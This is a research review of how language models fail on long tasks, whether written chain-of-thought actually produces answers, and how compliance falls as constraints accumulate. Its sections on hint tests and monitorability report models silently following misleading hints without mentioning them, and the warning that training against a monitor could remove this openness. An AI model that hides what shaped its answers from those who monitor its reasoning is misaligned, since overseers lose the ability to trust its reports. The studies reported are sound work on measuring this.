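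*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a related problem in which an early error can make the result wrong even if every later step is correct. An agent that leaves out a filter early in a data analysis may reuse the resulting table many times and produce a consistent but wrong report. This is ordinary propagation, as in the chain proposition. Self-conditioning is worse because it also makes new errors more likely.

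### How many steps fit in one answer

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the constant error rate that would produce each result if the model never recovered from an error.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
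| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

All four are reasoning models from 2025. When models had to answer directly, none of them, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100.

The implied error rates count only the errors that survive to the answer. A model that makes many mistakes in its reasoning and corrects them gets the same score as one that gets every step right the first time. Sums are also a relatively easy test, because a network can in principle add numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two-by-two tables of numbers (matrices) that the model had to multiply in order, which most likely cannot be done in parallel in the same way. Without written reasoning, the models could not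 multiply even two matrices. With it, they again did much better.

### How often models recover

Telling a model to check its work does not guarantee it will recover from earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but the checking made them reach their text limit sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. They reasoned at excessive length and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

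*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents, reports how often three models corrected their own wrong answers without outside help. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. One possible reason is that a strong model's few remaining errors come from the hardest questions. These rates describe whole answers, so we can't insert them into the formula for a chain of steps, but they are far too high for us to assume in general that recovery is negligible.

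Finding an error also gets harder as the work gets longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge each step in records of other agents' work. In the longest quarter of the records, models were 4 to 13 points less accurate at judging steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at locating the first error. If the same holds when a model reviews its own work, c falls with length while ε rises. *LEAD* (2026) treats the lack of recovery as the main bottleneck in long puzzles, and concludes that a model needs to break the puzzles into parts to stay reliable.

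### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over long solutions began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary, and checked every move with simulators.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
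- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones.

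Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

In another test, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this striking because finding a method should take much more work than following one.

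The number of moves alone did not determine when models failed. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks it made about 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve it made an error before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face fundamental barriers.

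### The first rebuttal and its errors

The same month, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of which Claude Opus wrote. One objection concerned output length. A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, and in a replication posted online, a model's list of moves broke off with a remark that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. A program that scores such an answer as a failure does not distinguish an inability to solve the puzzle from a decision not to write out every move.

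A more serious objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple had used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. The models had received a score of zero on the unsolvable puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. In the same reply, Lawsen points out that Apple asked models for the shortest solution in Blocks World, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted both.

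The rebuttal had errors of its own. Its first version assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, so that the length of the output grows with the square of the number of moves. A budget of 64,000 tokens would then run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. In practice, models write the list once. The first version also stated that a move takes 5 tokens, while its formulas used 10. With the corrected figures, the budget is enough for about twelve disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore revised the argument, and the corrected version proposes that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

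The program test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lawsen acknowledges that the sample was small, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. A correct program shows that a model knows the method. Because the computer makes the moves, the test does not show whether the model can carry out a long procedure itself, which Sinha and colleagues measured.

### Apple's answer and the replication

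In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and argued that neither change affects their conclusion. Their models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle has a solution. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. These early errors are wrong moves rather than lists cut short, so they are a good answer to the claim that the models merely stopped writing.

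They also responded to the suggestion that random sampling of tokens caused the failures. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with sampling but failed completely when it always chose the most likely token. Supplying the algorithm made no difference in Checker Jumping either, which they took as evidence that familiarity with the Tower of Hanoi did not explain the same result there.

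In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reported a replication in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten trials for each setting. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. According to the news site The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks but collapsed at eight, so output limits can't fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often going back and forth with legal moves that led nowhere.

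On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. That failure is therefore better evidence about those particular models than about reasoning models in general.

Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, even among versions of the same puzzle. The 100-pair version is long but simple. Four seats hold two complete pairs, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without breaking the rule, in 197 crossings of the same kind. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, a much shorter version with very few valid solutions.

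### What a sudden collapse means

A constant error rate per move can produce a sharp drop in accuracy if solutions lengthen fast enough, so such a drop does not necessarily mean that a model has reached the edge of what it understands. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if the model never recovers from an error. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would then succeed 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next five. DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this pattern. It succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight disks, so its expected success rate with nine was about 3%, and its accuracy did collapse there.

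Claude's results are harder to explain this way. If it solved 97% of five-disk puzzles, a constant error rate per move would give about 78% accuracy at eight disks, but its accuracy there was close to zero. It therefore made more errors per move on the larger puzzles. This matches the rising error rate in the running-total task but doesn't identify the cause, which could be length, earlier mistakes, the shorter reasoning or positions that are harder to track.

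Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if the models followed real procedures, and abruptly if the models relied on rules of thumb. They found abrupt declines on most puzzles. But a solver with a constant error rate would also fail abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi, so this result doesn't show which kind of reasoning the models used.

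The models ranked differently on different puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but solved logic problems through level six, while most models began to fail the logic problems at level three. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. If each model had a single error rate, the ranking would be roughly the same on every puzzle, so the rate must depend heavily on the kind of step. Utsho and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as failures, so some of the declines may reflect formatting errors.

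More recent models have also failed on long problems when they had no tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort, on logical circuits of depth 15, 127 and 255, and both models collapsed on the deep circuits. Every request on those circuits finished, so interrupted answers do not explain the collapse. However, a constant error rate could account for much of Sol's decline. With a 1% chance of error at each level, a model would have a 22% chance of solving all ten depth-15 circuits, as Sol did, but would solve only 28% of circuits at depth 127 and 8% at depth 255.

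*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model correctly carried out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a 128-bit fingerprint, through a series of tool calls in which each call depended on earlier results. The recorded run has 196 steps. An error anywhere in MD5 almost always changes the fingerprint completely, so a correct result is good evidence that every step was right. The system repeated basic arithmetic operations and compared the answers, which lowers the error rate of each step. The experiment is therefore consistent with the formula, and it shows that the length at which a system fails depends on how the work is organized.

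### Tasks measured in human hours

None of these puzzle tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest public models of late 2026. The best evidence on current models comes from time horizons, which Ward and colleagues measured for answers without written reasoning. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. The tasks had checkable answers and mostly involved software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR now estimates that the longest horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, down from the seven months in its 2025 work, which Sinha and colleagues cite.

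These hours do not convert directly into steps, because a person may spend an hour reading or thinking about one difficult idea. But if the person takes one necessary step per minute, a 27-hour task has 1,620 steps, and a model that never recovered from an error would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to succeed half the time. Agents on such tasks can run their code, see that a test has failed and try again, so they may well make errors much more often than this and repair most of them. A longer time horizon could therefore reflect fewer errors, better recovery or both.

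Either way, the result contradicts the prediction that compounding errors would confine language models to short tasks. Dziri and colleagues' propositions are still mathematically correct. If a model has a fixed error rate and does not recover from errors, its probability of success falls exponentially with length. But the propositions do not determine the length at which this begins to matter, and that length has grown roughly 27-fold in 20 months. If an agent can detect and repair its errors often enough, its probability of success need not fall exponentially towards zero.

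A model with a long horizon can still fail often. If the risk of failing were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of tasks that take a person about four hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, and many real tasks do not. When an agent writes a long report from a wrongly filtered table, no test catches the error, and the agent may have no reason to go back and look for it.

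## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

GPT-5 could multiply far larger numbers when it wrote out its reasoning, so the writing helps. But the written steps may not have produced a particular answer. A model asked for 7 × 49 might recall 343 and then write a long multiplication that arrives at the same number. Every step would be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without them.

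Reasoning is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. It is causally used if changing the steps would change the answer. The model that recalls 343 writes valid reasoning but does not use it. A model that drops the carry, reaches 283 and answers 283 uses its reasoning, even though that reasoning is invalid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. A model can use both at once, so a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer. The model may get the right value by the direct route, as it perhaps did in the restoration errors of *Faith and Fate*, or it may correct the mistake.

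A reader can check whether reasoning is valid. Finding out whether the model used it takes an experiment.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Much later work builds on four tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The main model tested had 175 billion weights and predated reasoning models, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences, so the measured rates are out of date.

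In the truncation test, researchers cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer at a given cut matched the one the model gave after the full chain, the sentences after that cut had probably not produced it.

In the mistake test, researchers replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a wrong version and let the model write the rest. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

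The last two columns below give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without and with the chain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28%, 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68%, 71% | 12% | 21% |
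| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71%, 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions. Even when the reasoning affected the answers, it did not always improve them. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

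The filler test replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the extra computing time helped by itself. It did not, but dots have since helped newer models such as DeepSeek V3. These models can therefore do useful computation that does not appear in their text.

The fourth test checked whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Another model paraphrased the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed.

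### How newer models handle planted errors

If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is planted in its chain of thought, it may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models often corrected mistakes. They took chains from nine open reasoning models, altered each at one of five points, and had the same model continue it eight times. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far.

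One problem is to find a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N (500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64). After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, a model with 14 billion weights wrote that the rule was not right and went back to the equation. In most settings, the models gave the correct answer in at least five of eight continuations for nearly all problems. The two strongest models stayed above 99% on this measure even after the researchers inserted five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

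Recovery usually began with a sentence expressing doubt, such as "wait". Such sentences made up about 15% of unaltered chains and a larger share after an alteration. Paraphrasing cut that share to about 7%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. This differs from the 2023 result and suggests that phrases that look like padding can affect what a model does next. Adding "Wait" after the alteration helped most when the inserted text came from an unrelated chain.

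These models reached the right answer by reading the error and writing more. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more text than in the original chain. Under the mistake test, their unchanged answers would misleadingly count as a sign of unused reasoning. However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models could solve, so recovery may be much less common on harder ones.

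Models can also fail to question working that someone else supplies. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school word problems and tested five kinds of change to those solutions. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each change.

| Change to the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18 | 58 | 7 |
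| Result converted to other units | 9 | 33 | 8 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Steps left out | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of them away. The altered solution said 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini continued from there to 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash was given the line 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and used 33.

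Arithmetic errors lowered the performance of small models most and did not lower that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's losses were not statistically significant. The unit results are harder to interpret, because a converted value can be correct and some questions do not specify a unit. The study measures how much a model relies on reasoning supplied in its prompt, which may differ from how much it relies on its own reasoning.

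### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint tests add a misleading cue to the question without editing the model's written reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced them in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers influenced the models' choices, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

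Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young examined the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the hint least often when it said they had given the same answer before (35.5%), and most often when it came from unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4%).

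The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment probably explain the difference. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% under a method that looked for keywords before consulting three judge models, but 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring. Such figures can show that omission is common, but a single percentage for a model is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

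Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

If a hint influenced the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, though the written steps may still have affected the answer. A model can work through a question properly and still use a hint to choose between two close options.

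### When the answer appears inside the network

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain of reasoning. For comparison, they had another model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

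On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means that accuracy rises equally fast from the text and from the internal vectors. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of the mismatch remained on the harder questions.

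They also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the models wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence that much of the text on the easier questions was unnecessary.

Compositional tasks give the opposite result. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained for these tasks. On a version of parity that involves counting how often a given digit occurs, the probe on Qwen3-32B did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit. Immediately afterwards, the probe was right 94% of the time. Early answers were also close to random on the sum task from *Faith and Fate*.

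A model could have a plan without knowing the answer, as a person can decide to count before knowing the total. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the length of the reasoning chain and its next few tokens. They could predict length reliably only when it followed the size of the input, and their token predictions soon got worse for tokens further ahead. They concluded that the models mostly plan one local step at a time.

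A probe can miss a plan stored in a form it was not trained to detect, so the evidence against a global plan is limited. The parity result is stronger evidence because the same probe easily decodes the answer once the count is complete. If the model had computed the parity earlier and stored it in the same form, the probe should have detected it then.

On knowledge questions, the probe did find an early hint of the answer. This hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave without written reasoning, so it seems closer to an initial guess than a finished solution.

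### Which steps matter

A model may rely on its written reasoning without relying on every step. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in the original answer changed. They ran this test both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered, then averaged the two effects. In a version updated in 2026, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's had almost no effect on competition mathematics answers. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer after earlier numbers were altered, even though a correct self-check followed them.

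These shares probably include steps that the model needed. Early in a long calculation, a model may be unable to reach the final answer even if the latest step is right, so changing that step has little immediate effect. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps scored higher on average. They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains with little loss of accuracy. But later steps can contain the results of earlier ones, so this does not show that the model could have written the remaining steps without the removed ones.

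In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point in a chain of reasoning and measured the share of continuations that reached the same answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, nearly every response contained at least one consequential step, while easier sets had fewer. In one chain, a line that questioned the coordinates of a point raised the share from about 52% to 94%, but a similar remark earlier had no effect. Judge models that read the text of the steps were poor at telling which ones were consequential.

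This method also misses some necessary steps. If a model writes the same carry in all 50 continuations, the comparison shows no effect from the carry, even though the calculation depends on it. For the same reason, a high chance of success at the start does not mean that the model has already worked out the answer. Du and colleagues found that thinking mode raised the share of responses that started with a high chance of success from 24% to 61%, and inferred that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the models may just have been more likely to reason correctly once they started.

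### Problems too hard to solve without writing

In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that a model that cannot do a calculation in a single pass has to write some of it down, where a reader can find it. They tested this only on Gemini models, using hints that the models had to decode.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models, mostly with questions that each model could answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag. A complex hint gave a rule such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and so points to option C.

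Every model silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points in the least affected models and 38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, at 17 points, though its complex hints were of a different type. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always showed the calculation.

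This supports the argument, but a model that has to work out a hint may also become less willing to follow it, and the experiment cannot separate that from an inability to decode the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could do it silently. The models' openness was therefore partly a habit, and the researchers warn that training against a monitor could remove it.

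The same problem can require written reasoning from one model but not another. On hints based on multiplying large numbers, most models needed to write out their reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. These hints are easier than they look because the product's remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each factor. A model that uses this shortcut can skip most of the multiplication, so the length of the full procedure can overstate how much the model has to write.

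It is also difficult to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought compared with when it was only asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. Studies that only ask for a direct answer can therefore greatly understate how necessary the chain is.

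The evidence suggests that hard combined tasks make models depend more on what they write. Lanham and colleagues found that in addition problems, the chain changed the answer more often for harder sums and for smaller models. The parity and GPQA-Diamond results suggest that newer models also depend more on the chain when tasks are harder. But *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model can depend on its chain and still do other relevant computation that it never writes down.

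Greater dependence on the written steps also does not make them more likely to be right. On a hard problem, the model is less likely to reach the answer another way, so an uncorrected error in the steps is more likely to spoil it. The correct answers that remain can then be a misleading sample. In *Faith and Fate*, many of GPT-3's correct products had errors in the working, perhaps because the few attempts that succeeded were largely those in which the answer did not depend on the steps.

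## Many constraints on one answer

A request for an essay has many acceptable answers, unlike a long multiplication, which has only one. Each rule added to the request excludes some of those answers.

### From one rule to thousands

The usual way to test how well models follow such rules comes from IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), IFEval has about 500 prompts and 25 types of verifiable constraint, such as writing more than 400 words. Most prompts have only one or two constraints, and leading models now score close to 100%. FollowBench then added constraints to a request one at a time, up to five, and used a strong model as judge. Harada and colleagues used up to ten constraints and checked them with programs.

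Models can struggle to follow even a single constraint. Ordered CommonGen (2025) tests whether they can write a sentence that mentions given concepts in a given order. According to Vasileva, the best of 36 models kept to the order only 75% of the time.

Other tests use very long lists of easy constraints. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on a list of 5,000.

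This is a great improvement, but only on one kind of constraint. A required word has to appear just once, anywhere in the report. The score is also a per-part rate. Including 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out about 50, so the all-parts rate would be close to zero. Other rules give very different limits, so there is no single number of instructions that a model can follow. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, and the model could handle 37 or 38 such rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Kutomanov reports that with 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however the prompt presented them.

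### Why judge models fail on long lists

A judge model can check tone or persona, which a short program cannot. But when an answer counts as correct only if it meets every constraint, the judge's errors compound. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B was right about 73% of the time when judging whether a response followed an instruction. If its errors were independent and each response had ten instructions, it would judge all ten correctly for only about 4% of responses.

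A lenient judge does the most harm when there are many constraints, because many answers then break only one or two, and the judge passes them if it misses those violations. This would explain why GPT-4o's scores in Harada and colleagues' test were so much more inflated with ten instructions than with five. The judge also has to track every constraint, so it may miss some, just as the model that wrote the answer did.

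Elder and colleagues had Llama rewrite its responses to ten instructions five times, then had either Llama or a program select the best version. The per-part rate rose from 66% to 70% when Llama chose and to 75% when the program did.

Judges are more useful for comparing models than for measuring their absolute scores. Xu and colleagues scored the same responses with three judges and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the models' ranking.

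Programs also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time. Vasileva audited an early version of the test described below and found that about 10% of the recorded failures were doubtful. Most often, a model had obeyed a rule and then added a note that broke it, for example by stating that the text avoided the letter "j". Later versions scored only the text between two answer tags, which removed most of these cases.

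### Fifteen models and 36 constraints

Vasileva's study is the most detailed on how success falls as constraints are added. It tests 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and several open models. Each prompt contains 1 to 12 of 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs. A filter removes impossible combinations, such as exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each.

One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints:

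- no letter "e" anywhere
- exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences
- no word longer than eight characters
- the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

For k constraints, the average per-part rate closely follows

per-part rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each added constraint therefore lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. The curve fitted to prompts with up to eight constraints predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 points on average. With eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. With twelve constraints, they satisfied all twelve 1.4% of the time.

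The table gives the per-part rate for some of the models and the number of constraints at which the all-parts rate first falls below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-parts rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
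| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer constraints. The average curve falls smoothly, by roughly a third with each added constraint, and does not drop more sharply where it crosses 50%. Vasileva nevertheless calls the collapse a phase transition, a term for an abrupt change such as water freezing.

Vasileva also notes that a limit of five or six constraints is close to estimates of human working memory, but does not claim a shared cause. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the limit depends heavily on the kind of constraint.

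### Which constraints suffer most

Models easily met some constraints alone but often failed to meet them in combination. The second column below is an average over all prompts, which had from 1 to 12 constraints.

| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
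| Sentences begin in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Exact number of paragraphs, with a minimum length | 100% | 40% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% |

Relative to their original levels, pass rates fell on average about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on particular words and letters. A model can avoid a word by choosing another wherever it would fit, and it can meet a requirement to include a word by using it once, anywhere in the text. But a sentence count depends on the whole text, and any sentence added for another purpose changes it. An ordering rule applies to how each sentence relates to its neighbours, and the model can't go back to fix an earlier one.

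Vasileva supports this explanation with partial scores. A 48-word answer to a request for 50 words fails, but gets a partial score of about 0.96. If models often narrowly miss a constraint, their average partial score is well above their pass rate. Vasileva takes a large gap between the two as a sign that models understand the constraint but can't maintain it. Compliance tended to decline faster for constraints with a larger gap, with a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the decline.

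This evidence is only moderately strong. A constraint's difficulty on its own predicted the decline almost as well, with a correlation of 0.57. The partial score also depends on how the checker awards credit, since an answer can earn partial credit for coming close to a word count, but a diagram in a strict data format is usually either right or wrong.

A model can pass a constraint without following it in the intended way. One prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus counted and revised its draft but failed, ending with sentences of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

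### What models give up when rules conflict

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with constraints that could not all be met, to see which ones the models would break. When a prompt banned a letter and required words containing it, models included the words in at least 73% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. When a prompt asked for certain numbers as digits but also banned digits, models nearly always left the digits out. When sentence lengths had to alternate between short and long but also steadily rise or fall, models more often alternated them, which is closer to ordinary prose.

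Vasileva concludes that models prioritize including a named word over avoiding a letter, and prohibitions over requirements. These priorities are hard to distinguish from differences in difficulty. Avoiding a letter is hard even without a conflict (the pass rate is 47%), whereas including given words is easy. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a short refusal usually contains no digits and so satisfies a ban on digits. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals, so these models probably refused some impossible tasks too.

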